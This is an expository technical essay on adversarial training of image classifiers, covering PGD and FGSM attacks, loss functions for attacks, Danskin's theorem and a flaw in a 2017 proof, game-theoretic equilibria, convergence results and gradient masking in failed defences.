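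This equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if all are false. Setting every input to one half would cheat, because three halves already add up to more than 1. The network therefore also computes |a − ½| for each variable, using two ReLUs, and this term reaches its highest value of ½ only if a is exactly 0 or 1. With n clauses and k variables, the sum of all the terms reaches n + k/2 only if the puzzle has a solution. The permitted inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½, so a method that always found the maximum over such a ball could solve any 3-SAT puzzle. (The extra term that Katz and colleagues print for this step does not exclude one half, but the one used here does, so their conclusion stands.)

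The Reluplex solver can settle small cases exactly. It was used on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Trying every combination of ReLU states would mean about 10⁹⁰ cases, but Reluplex avoided most of that work because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. An image classifier can have hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, and adversarial training would need a new exact solution for every example at every update.

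NP-completeness is a worst-case result over all possible networks. Trained networks may be easier, and an approximate search may come close enough to the maximum.

### From one step to many

The cheapest search is the single signed step of Goodfellow and colleagues, now known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises with each pixel, and sgn keeps only the sign of each rate. If the loss were linear across the whole ℓ∞ ball, this perturbation would be exactly the worst one, for the same reason as in the linear classifier.

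Curvature can make the FGSM step lower the loss instead of raising it. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1 and the loss is L(δ) = δ − 2δ². At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM moves the full distance to δ = 1, where the loss is −1, below its starting value of 0. A search with steps of 0.25 reaches δ = 0.25 after one step, where the slope is zero and the loss is at its maximum of 0.125.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the signed step with a smaller step size α and corrects the result each time:

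$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_S\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Π_S is the projection onto S, the operation that moves a point outside S to the nearest point inside it. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit, the procedure is:

1. Choose a random starting change δ, with every coordinate between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and add +α or −α to each coordinate, following the gradient's sign.
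3. Project onto the ball by replacing any coordinate above ε with ε and any below −ε with −ε.
4. Clip x + δ so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and return the final δ.

The procedure is called "descent" because it is gradient descent on the negative of the loss. For an ℓ2 ball, projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than that.

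Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of size 2 inside a radius of 8, and their MNIST network with 40 steps of 0.01 inside a radius of 0.3. In both cases, the steps together can move a pixel from the centre of its allowed range to the edge, but not all the way from one edge to the other. The team saw no benefit in running several searches per batch, because each example gets a new random start each time it comes up in training.

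The step size matters because a signed step is equally long on a steep slope and a gentle one. In the example above, steps of 0.2 would take the search to 0.2 and then to 0.4, after which it would alternate between the two forever. The highest loss it found would be 0.12. Auto-PGD (APGD), a later version included in AutoAttack, adjusts the step size during the search.

Even this improved search often stops too soon. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) took two of AutoAttack's searches, one of them APGD, and raised their iteration limits to 500 on 88 CIFAR-10 images and to 1,000 on 85 images from a hundred-class part of ImageNet. The iteration at which each search found its best value varied from image to image and mostly came after the default limit. Liang and colleagues object that these methods stop when they reach their iteration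 limit, without checking the quality of the answer. Their own solver estimates how close the result is to a point where no small allowed change would improve it. This estimate can reveal an unfinished search, but it can't show whether the result is the global maximum or only a local one.

If a search ends at a low peak, it has to restart from a different point to find a higher one. For example, L(δ) = δ² + 0.2δ on the same interval has a peak of 0.8 at δ = −1 and a higher one of 1.2 at δ = 1. Gradient ascent from any point left of −0.1 ends at the lower peak. A uniformly random start therefore has a 45% chance of ending there, but the chance that five independent starts all do is less than 2%.

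Restarting PGD lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. At ε = 0.3, the network's accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM and 93.2% against one 40-step run of PGD. Accuracy fell to 90.4% with 20 restarts of 40 steps and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps. A single 40-step run therefore missed adversarial examples for about 4% of the test images.

### The landscape experiment

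These misses are smaller than the non-concave loss might suggest. An experiment by Mądry and colleagues with 100,000 restarts helps to explain why. They used five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising.

For each image and network, the final losses had no extreme outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and their directions from the original image were close to perpendicular. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The ball therefore contains many separate maxima of similar height, and any of them is good enough for most purposes.

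From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network resistant to PGD also resists every other "first-order" attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist opponents with a realistic amount of computing time. Nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients, so a network that resisted first-order attacks would resist most of the attacks then in use.

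Random restarts are poor evidence about rare maxima. If 100,000 starts produce no unusually high maximum, one can be 95% confident only that the starting points leading to one fill less than about 0.003% of the ball. In high dimensions, even a wide region can fill a far smaller fraction of the volume. A region half as wide as the ball in each of MNIST's 784 dimensions fills one part in 2⁷⁸⁴ of it. If PGD reached an unusually high maximum only from starting points in that region, the experiment would almost certainly miss it.

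Ten images are also a small sample, and similar losses do not always mean the same outcome, since for some MNIST images certain restarts caused an error and others did not. The conjecture doesn't cover gradient-free attacks, which later showed that the same kind of MNIST network was vulnerable to ℓ2 changes. I think the experiment is good evidence that PGD usually finds a typical local maximum, but almost no evidence about the highest one.

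### When a higher loss is not an error

All of these searches maximise cross-entropy as a proxy for the number of errors. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the model may correctly classify even the input that exactly maximises cross-entropy.

Suppose there are ten classes and the opponent can reach two altered images. On the first, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and every other class less than that, so it classifies the image correctly with a loss of −log 0.11 = 2.21. On the second, the true class gets 0.49 and one wrong class gets 0.51, so the model misclassifies the image, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns the first image, and the model is recorded as having withstood the attack.

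The conflict can arise only with three or more classes. With K classes, the cross-entropy of a correct prediction can be anywhere between 0 and log K, while that of a wrong prediction is at least log 2, or 0.693. For two classes, these ranges meet only at log 2. They overlap from 0.693 to 2.303 for ten classes, and from 0.693 to 6.908 for a thousand.

Robey and colleagues also give an example in which the move that maximises cross-entropy leaves the answer right, while another allowed move makes it wrong. A linear classifier takes two inputs and computes the logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for classes 1, 2 and 3. At the point (0, −1) the logits are 1, 0 and 0, so it correctly chooses class 1. The opponent may move the point by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest, at 0.970, after the move (0, 0.8), which changes the logits to 0.2, 0 and 0 and leaves class 1 as the answer. The move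 (0.566, 0.566) gives logits of about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly chooses class 3, with a loss of only 0.920. The first move has the higher loss because it raises both wrong logits relative to the true one, while the second raises only one.

### Different goals for attacker and defender

Their remedy is to have the attacker maximise the margin of error, which is the amount by which a wrong class outscores the true one. Writing z_j for the logit of class j, the new problem is:

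$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\neq y}\big[z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

If the highest margin is positive, δ* produces an error, and if it is negative, no perturbation in S can. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, since a low value limits the number of errors. The problem is bilevel, meaning that the solution of one optimisation problem enters another. The game is no longer zero-sum because the attacker and defender optimise different quantities.

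The margin is a better objective for the attacker, but maximising it is as hard as before. The 3-SAT construction also applies to differences of logits, and a gradient search can still stop at a local maximum below the global one.

Robey and colleagues also overstate the problem when they claim that using a surrogate loss in the original min-max problem removes all guarantees about the trained model. If the average true worst-case loss is below 0.693, it still limits the share of examples open to attack. Above 0.693 it gives no limit, so the guarantee is valid but often useless.

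Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class (nine per image on CIFAR-10) and keeps the result with the highest margin. They trained a mid-sized network at ε = 8/255 and tested it with five attacks. The robust figures below are the lowest accuracy under any single attack, first for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and then for the final one.

| Training method | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training |
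|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

With ten steps each, BETA gains only 0.7 points over PGD at the best checkpoint, though it computes many more gradients. Two other ten-step methods in the same comparison reach 43.34% and 44.81%, so the new objective does not stand out at that checkpoint. The difference is larger at the end of training, when the PGD model has lost four points to robust overfitting and the BETA models almost none.

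When used to evaluate trained models, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on each of nine leading CIFAR-10 networks and was about five times as fast on average. An existing targeted version of APGD, which also compares the true class with particular wrong ones, matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine. The margin objective is clearly useful for attacks, but BETA has no clear advantage over targeted APGD.

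### Recent work on the choice of loss

Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, published in 2026, isolated the effect of the loss by changing it while keeping the rest of APGD almost the same. Besides cross-entropy they used the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, and the denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change this ratio, but it can make cross-entropy almost flat when the model classifies the input correctly, so the gradient gives the search little guidance.

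The table gives the accuracy of three networks of the same design after 100 attack steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A lower figure means a stronger attack. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Loss used in the search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28 | 44.06 | 37.43 |
| DLR | 68.23 | 39.59 | 32.52 |
| DLR to start, then cross-entropy | 69.55 | 43.01 | 36.45 |
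| Cross-entropy to start, then DLR | 67.67 | 39.00 | 31.44 |
| Targeted DLR, several wrong classes | 67.29 | 38.81 | 31.28 |

An attack that initialises the search with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR comes within 0.4 points of the targeted attack. On CIFAR-10 it took 276 seconds, while the targeted attack took 1,938. Al-Najjar and Jelasity attribute its performance to the strong early gradients of cross-entropy and the steadier later progress of DLR.

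Cross-entropy alone falls short of the targeted attack by 3.0 points with 10 classes, 5.3 with 100 and 6.2 with 200. One would expect this pattern if the overlap between correct and wrong answers causes the problem, but the number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the shortfall was 4.3 points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with only 10 classes.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar ordering on other networks. On a CIFAR-100 model, APGD reduced accuracy to 33.55% with cross-entropy and 28.85% with DLR. An attack that directly minimises the true class's lead reduced it to 27.90% in two minutes, and AutoAttack reduced it to 27.68% in 45 minutes.

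Their main theorem is that a loss ranks whole models in the same order as worst-case error, on every dataset and at every radius, only if it is a positive multiple of the error count plus an amount that depends on the label. Cross-entropy, DLR and even the margin lack this property. For each of them, a model with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case loss than a model with almost none.

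Averaging the margin over images can make a worse model look better. Suppose that under the worst perturbations one model classifies all of 100 images correctly, each with a lead of 0.1. A second model gets 99 of them wrong by 0.1 and the last one right with a lead of 100. The average lead is 0.1 for the first model and about 0.9 for the second, so the second looks better. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so one very confident answer can't cancel so many errors, but it can still misrank models. A ten-class model that gives the true class a probability of 0.11 on every image, and every other class less, is always right. Its loss is about three times that of a model that always gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51.

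Le and colleagues also used attacks to estimate cross-entropy and the error count for trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, and found pairs that the two measures ranked in opposite orders. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) treats the two measures separately, deriving lower bounds on the worst-case cross-entropy itself. For models trained with cross-entropy, these bounds are sharper than the earlier ones based on counting errors.

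## Updating the model against the worst perturbation

The search returns one perturbation for each image, which the parameter update treats as fixed. But the search looked for the worst perturbation under the current parameters, and a different one may be worst after the update. So it isn't obvious that training on the perturbed image lowers the worst-case loss. The standard proof that it does, published in 2017, contains an error discovered in 2023.

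### The training loop

In his course at EPFL, a Swiss university, Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, presents the method as ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a search inside it. With learning rate η and batches of K examples, it runs as follows:

1. Initialise the parameters θ.
2. Draw K examples from the training set.
3. For each example (xᵢ, yᵢ), hold θ fixed and search for a perturbation δᵢ that makes the loss as high as possible, usually with PGD from a random start.
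4. Compute the gradient of L(θ, xᵢ+δᵢ, yᵢ) with respect to θ, treating δᵢ as a constant.
5. Average the K gradients and subtract η times the average from θ.
6. Discard the perturbations and go back to step 2 with a new batch.

Step 3 uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, and step 4 uses the gradient with respect to the weights. With seven PGD steps, each update needs eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in standard training.

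The three-weight classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5), and the worst perturbation of size 0.1 turns the input (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.2, 0.1). At the perturbed input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (−0.117, −0.078, −0.039). One update with η = 1 and the offset held fixed changes the weights to (2.117, −0.922, 0.539) and lowers the exact worst-case loss from 0.493 to 0.472. No weight changes sign, so the same perturbation is still the worst one.

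### Danskin's theorem

For a single example, write the worst-case loss as φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x+δ, y), and let S*(θ) be the set of all perturbations that reach this maximum. The directional derivative φ′(θ; h) is the rate at which φ changes when θ starts to move in the direction h. John Danskin's theorem of 1966 assumes that S is closed and bounded and that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. Then

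$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

If only one perturbation reaches the maximum, the formula has a single term, so φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is the one computed in step 4. This gradient needs no correction for how the worst δ changes with θ, because a small shift away from a maximiser does not increase the loss to first order, and perturbations with clearly lower loss stay below the maximum when θ changes only slightly.

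If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, φ changes at the rate of whichever tied loss rises fastest, so a step lowers φ only if it lowers the loss at every tied perturbation.

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that if δ is any one maximiser and the gradient of the loss there is not zero, then a small step against that gradient lowers φ. This corollary would justify the training loop even when several perturbations tie for worst, since the search would only have to find one of them. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false, because the step can raise the worst-case loss however small the learning rate.

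The proof by Mądry and colleagues contains a mistake. They apply the theorem with h equal to the gradient. The maximum is then at least h·h, which is positive, so φ rises along the gradient. They conclude that φ falls in the opposite direction, which would follow if φ were differentiable. But where two losses tie, φ can have a kink and rise in both directions.

Suppose two perturbations tie at θ = (0, 0), and near that point their losses, leaving out a shared constant, are θ₁ and −0.5θ₁ + θ₂. The worst-case loss is

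$$f(\theta)=\max(\theta_1,\ -0.5\,\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

The two gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Training on the first perturbation alone takes a step along (−1, 0), which lowers the first loss at rate 1 but raises the second at rate 0.5, so f rises at rate 0.5. Training on the second perturbation alone takes a step along (0.5, −1), which raises the first loss, and therefore f, at rate 0.5.

A direction that lowers both losses exists. The weighted averages of the two gradients form a line segment, their convex hull, and the point on it closest to the origin is about (0.31, 0.46). Moving along minus this vector lowers both losses at a rate of 0.31. For any number of tied losses, the shortest vector v in the convex hull of their gradients has an inner product of at least ‖v‖² with each gradient, so a step along −v lowers every tied loss unless v is zero.

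If v is zero, no direction gives a first-order decrease. Cevher uses a counterexample of this kind, the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains the maximum. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so the corollary implies that decreasing θ lowers |θ|, but |θ| is already at its minimum. Linear classifiers trained against ℓ∞ changes have the same kink, because their margin penalty ε‖w‖₁ contains a term ε|wᵢ| for each weight. When a weight is zero, changing its input has no effect, so every value of δᵢ gives the same loss.

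### Descending against several perturbations at once

Latorre and colleagues turned the correct reading of the theorem into an algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts it to text classifiers, sets out the computation. Instead of one perturbation per example, the algorithm collects M of them, giving M versions of the batch and M batch gradients g₁, …, g_M. It then solves a small optimisation problem for the weights:

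$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha_m\ge0,\ \sum\alpha_m=1}\Big\|\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m g_m\Big\|^2$$

The update direction is the negative of the resulting vector, rescaled to length one. With finite M, this approximates the steepest descent direction, because the M versions may leave out equally bad perturbations.

Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, DDi was more stable than PGD training and made networks robust faster in the early stages. The networks had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values using the statistics of the current batch. They concede that PGD training still gives better results on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, a co-author, told his students that "the lack of descent does not seem to matter" in practice.

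One possible reason is that exact ties are rare. φ is differentiable at almost every θ, and where it is differentiable, all maximisers have the same gradient, so the corollary holds. But near-ties seem to be common, since restarted PGD searches end at many separate perturbations with similar losses. With a near-tie, a step of ordinary length can increase the worst-case loss. In the example above, suppose the second loss starts 0.01 below the first. A step along (−1, 0) lowers f at first, but a step longer than 0.02 leaves f higher than it began.

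The loop can also recover from a bad step, because the next search finds the perturbation that the step made worse. If the example starts at zero and each step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient of whichever loss is larger, f goes from 0 to 0.05, −0.05, −0.025 and −0.1. After 13 steps it is −0.4, exactly the value that 13 steps of 0.1 times the shortest vector would give. Some steps increase f, but their average direction is right. This function is convex, and the theory of such zigzag descent is well developed for convex functions. It gives no such assurance for deep networks, although the same self-correction may well explain much of PGD's success.

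Ties are one gap between the theorem and the practice, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two others. A ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds local maxima. They noted that the points without a gradient fill no volume, so training should never land on one. To deal with local maxima, they considered a smaller set S′ around the perturbation that PGD found, in which that perturbation is the global maximum. A step that lowers the worst-case loss over S′ still makes progress against that perturbation, but the worst-case loss over S may rise.

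An inexact search can also stop training altogether. Liang and colleagues extend Danskin's theorem to losses with kinks, but their version requires at least one exact maximiser to produce a valid gradient. They describe a case where the search settles on a suboptimal point at which the gradient with respect to θ is zero, so gradient descent can't proceed. Maini and colleagues also concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to PGD training, and justify the method by the robustness it produces.

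### The first networks trained against PGD

Mądry and colleagues, whose results made PGD training the standard method, used two networks for CIFAR-10. One was a residual network, a deep design in which shortcuts carry values past some layers, and the other was a version ten times as wide. They trained both with random crops and flips of the images. The table gives the percentage of all 10,000 test images that each network classified correctly, with attacks limited to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

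| Network and training data | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, clean images | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard width, FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard width, PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Ten times wider, clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Ten times wider, FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ten times wider, PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

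The networks trained on FGSM perturbations classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, and misclassified every PGD image. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces such a restricted set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them. At smaller radii, where the loss is closer to linear, FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

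Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points and its accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.1 points. Robust training demands more capacity because a classifier that must give the same answer throughout a box around each image generally needs a more complicated boundary than one that only has to classify the images themselves correctly. The MNIST experiments are consistent with this. They started with a network whose two convolutional layers had two and four filters (small pattern detectors), then repeatedly doubled its size. For a fixed attack, the loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks grew.

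The main MNIST network had layers of 32 and 64 filters followed by 1,024 fully connected units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean images correctly but only 6.4% of images perturbed by FGSM at a radius of 0.3. After PGD training, it classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. The PGD-trained network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, all of them thresholding filters like those Maini and colleagues later found. Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

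They also tested attacks made without access to the trained network. Seven-step PGD perturbations computed on the wide CIFAR-10 network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Perturbations computed on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those computed on a copy trained only on clean images reduced it to 86.0%, just below its accuracy on clean images.

The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, which Mądry and colleagues took as a sign that they were "successfully solving" the min-max problem. This is weaker evidence than they suggested, because the loss was measured only on perturbations that the training attack found. FGSM-trained networks also did very well on the perturbations they trained on. Accuracy under longer searches is more informative. It was 45.8% on CIFAR-10, which Mądry and colleagues called "far from satisfactory". Later networks score far higher,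 even under stronger attacks.

### Whether it matters who moves first

In the min-max problem, the defender chooses a model first and the opponent then chooses perturbations. If the opponent had to choose first, the defender could do at least as well and perhaps much better. The order makes no difference if the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, which is a model and a set of perturbations such that neither side would gain by changing its own choice alone.

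A small example shows that a saddle point need not exist. Suppose the defender can choose between models A and B, and the opponent between two perturbations of one image, the first of which fools only A and the second only B. No pair of choices is a saddle point, because one side would always gain by switching. If the defender moves first, the opponent can always fool the chosen model, but a defender who moves second can always choose the model that classifies the image correctly. If the defender instead picks A or B by a coin toss after the opponent has committed, either perturbation succeeds only half the time.

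In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot and colleagues showed that a more general game has no pure equilibrium, and concluded that there may be no deterministic classifier that withstands every attack. They proposed mixtures, which choose at random among a finite set of classifiers, and gave a toy problem in which a mixture beats adversarial training. To build a mixture, they look for a second classifier that withstands the attacks that work on the first.

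Adding a second classifier also gives the opponent new targets. Suppose that on 40 of 100 images A and B can each be fooled, but never by the same perturbation, and that B can also be fooled on 10 images where A is safe. A alone gets 40 images wrong in the worst case, while an even mixture gets 25 wrong on average. If B can be fooled on 50 extra images instead of 10, the mixture gets 45 wrong, which is worse than A alone. The benefit also depends on the opponent having only one attempt, because someone who can submit the same altered image repeatedly will soon have it classified by the model it fools.

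Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) argued in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the opponent must be allowed to randomise too. They proved that the game then has no duality gap, meaning that the best average loss the defender can guarantee is the same whoever commits first. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist. They also gave the first algorithms for learning a mixture of classifiers whose loss comes close to this optimum.

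Randomising helps less if the loss is cross-entropy. The loss −log p is convex in the probability p given to the true label, so a single model that averages the probabilities of A and B has a loss no higher than the mixture's average loss, whatever the perturbation. Choosing between A and B at random can therefore give a lower error rate than the averaged model, but never a lower cross-entropy. The scheme of García Trillos and García Trillos, in which the learner chooses a distribution over parameters, allows a related simplification. In their main example, these are the parameters of single neurons and the classifier adds up the neurons' outputs, so the distribution describes one very wide two-layer network that classifies images without any random draw.

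Alternating play can miss a pure equilibrium even when one exists. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a linear classifier on data with robust and non-robust features. They prove that the game has a unique pure equilibrium, which is robust, but that the classifier and the adversary may never reach it if they take turns playing the best response to each other's last move.

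Such a cycle can arise with a single weak feature. Suppose its average value is +0.1 for the positive class and −0.1 for the negative class, and the opponent can shift it by 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the opponent shifts the averages to −0.2 and +0.2. A classifier retrained on those data gives it a negative weight. The opponent then shifts the averages to +0.4 and −0.4, the next classifier returns to a positive weight, and the cycle repeats. At equilibrium, the opponent shifts both averages to zero and the classifier ignores the feature. The ordinary training loop takes small steps and recomputes the attack after each one, so in this example the weight would hover near zero instead of swinging between large values.

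The min-max objective can have a solution even without a pure equilibrium. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) treats adversarial training as a sequential game. Its solution is a global minimax point, which consists of parameters with the lowest possible worst-case loss and a perturbation that attains that loss. Under mild conditions at least one such point exists, though it may not be unique. The sequential game fits the case of a company that releases a fixed model, which attackers can then study. Whether training reaches a global minimax point is still an open problem.

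### Convergence results

Gradient methods can fail on even simple min-max problems. Suppose θ is chosen to minimise the loss θδ and δ to maximise it, with no limit on either, so the equilibrium is (0, 0). If both are updated simultaneously by gradient steps with a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step and is 1.64 times its starting value after 100 steps. Adversarial training avoids this divergence by searching for the worst δ before each update of θ. With δ limited to the range from −1 to 1, θ moves towards zero in steps of 0.1 and then stays within 0.1 of it.

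For neural networks, the loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ, and the available theorems rely on strong assumptions. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora analyse two-layer networks of any width, from any initialisation, on linearly separable data. They bound the number of iterations needed for the whole adversarial training procedure. Their attack maximises a reflected loss, which for the logistic loss is −log(1 + e^m) at margin m. Both losses rise as the margin falls, but when the model classifies an example correctly by a large margin, the gradient of the logistic loss almost vanishes. The gradient of the reflected loss stays large, so the attack doesn't stall there. The assumption about the data is strong, since a linear classifier would already fit such data.

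The equilibrium result of García Trillos and García Trillos, described earlier, does not require convexity or concavity. However, it relies on smoothness assumptions that ReLU networks generally violate, and it penalises the adversary's perturbations instead of limiting them to a fixed radius.

Much recent theory relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For a function f with lowest value f*, it requires a constant μ > 0 such that

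$$\tfrac12\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(f(\theta)-f^*\big)$$

at every θ. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck elsewhere, even if f isn't convex. A two-sided PL condition also requires the equivalent for the opponent's maximisation.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, derive such a condition for two-layer networks. They consider games whose convex–concave structure is hidden by the networks' non-convex dependence on their weights. If the networks are wide enough and suitably initialised, the two-sided PL condition holds with high probability, and alternating gradient steps converge to a global Nash equilibrium. They believe this is the first such guarantee for games involving two-layer networks.

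Two papers use other forms of the PL condition. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (2026) uses an n-sided version for games whose players need not have opposite objectives. Robey and colleagues' attacker and defender also optimise different quantities, although their game is sequential. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) studies problems where only the opponent's side satisfies the condition, and finds that the basic method of alternating noisy gradient steps is not optimal for them.

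Standard adversarial training probably doesn't meet the condition on the opponent's side. That condition rules out local maxima below the global one, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, the runs ended at maxima of different heights. No theorem here covers the deep ReLU networks in the table above, which were trained with a few PGD steps inside a hard radius.

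## Empirical robustness: what failed attacks show

Because no theorem guarantees that these networks are robust, researchers judge them by their empirical robust accuracy. This is only an upper bound on their true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where the others failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

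Results from several attacks should be combined image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on 30 of 100 images and another also fools it on 30, with 10 images in common. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but together they fool the network on 50 images, so the estimate of robust accuracy should be 50%. A third attack can only lower that estimate or leave it unchanged.

A failed attack is some evidence of robustness. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attack was to find an adversarial example if one existed. That likelihood is close to zero for some networks.

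### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if they are useless for finding adversarial examples that exist. For example, suppose the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) now rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score. At the input (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), rounding removes any tiny change, so the gradient is zero. A gradient attack that starts at this input never moves, and its user records a success for the defence at any radius. But the change (−0.3, +0.3, −0.3) still lowers the score from 0.8 to −0.25 and flips the label.

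Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design. They found three causes. Some defences contain steps, like the rounding above, that have no useful derivative. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed on one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Others pass the image through a long chain of computations, along which the gradient vanishes or explodes.

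Networks can also learn to mask their gradients during training. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues are the clearest example discussed so far. They withstood one-step attacks but misclassified every image perturbed by PGD.

### Published defences that failed

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed, without proof, to be robust against a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model. They left out the method of Sinha and colleagues because it came with a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks that stayed within the limits set by each paper defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the seventh kept 55% on MNIST. Some of these figures are for defences tested without the adversarial training that their inventors had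 suggested adding.

Adding adversarial training to a defence did not always help. One of the seven defences replaced pixel values with coarse binary codes, and its inventors reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack but reduced it to 30% with their own. PGD training without the codes kept 47% accuracy at the same radius, so the codes had made the network less robust. This was probably because the attack used in training was weak, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

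Athalye and colleagues recommend adaptive evaluation as the remedy. The evaluator designs the attack after the defence is complete, knowing fully how it works, and is limited only by the stated threat model. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing time because a defence that only makes attacks ten times slower is no more robust. If the defence changes afterwards, the evaluation has to start again.

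Adaptive evaluation is hard to do well on one's own defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined defences whose inventors had tried to attack them adaptively. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), new adaptive attacks still broke many of those defences.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- one-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks;
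- attacks that use no gradients do better than attacks that use them;
- some accuracy survives even when the opponent may change the image without limit;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius does not make attacks more successful.

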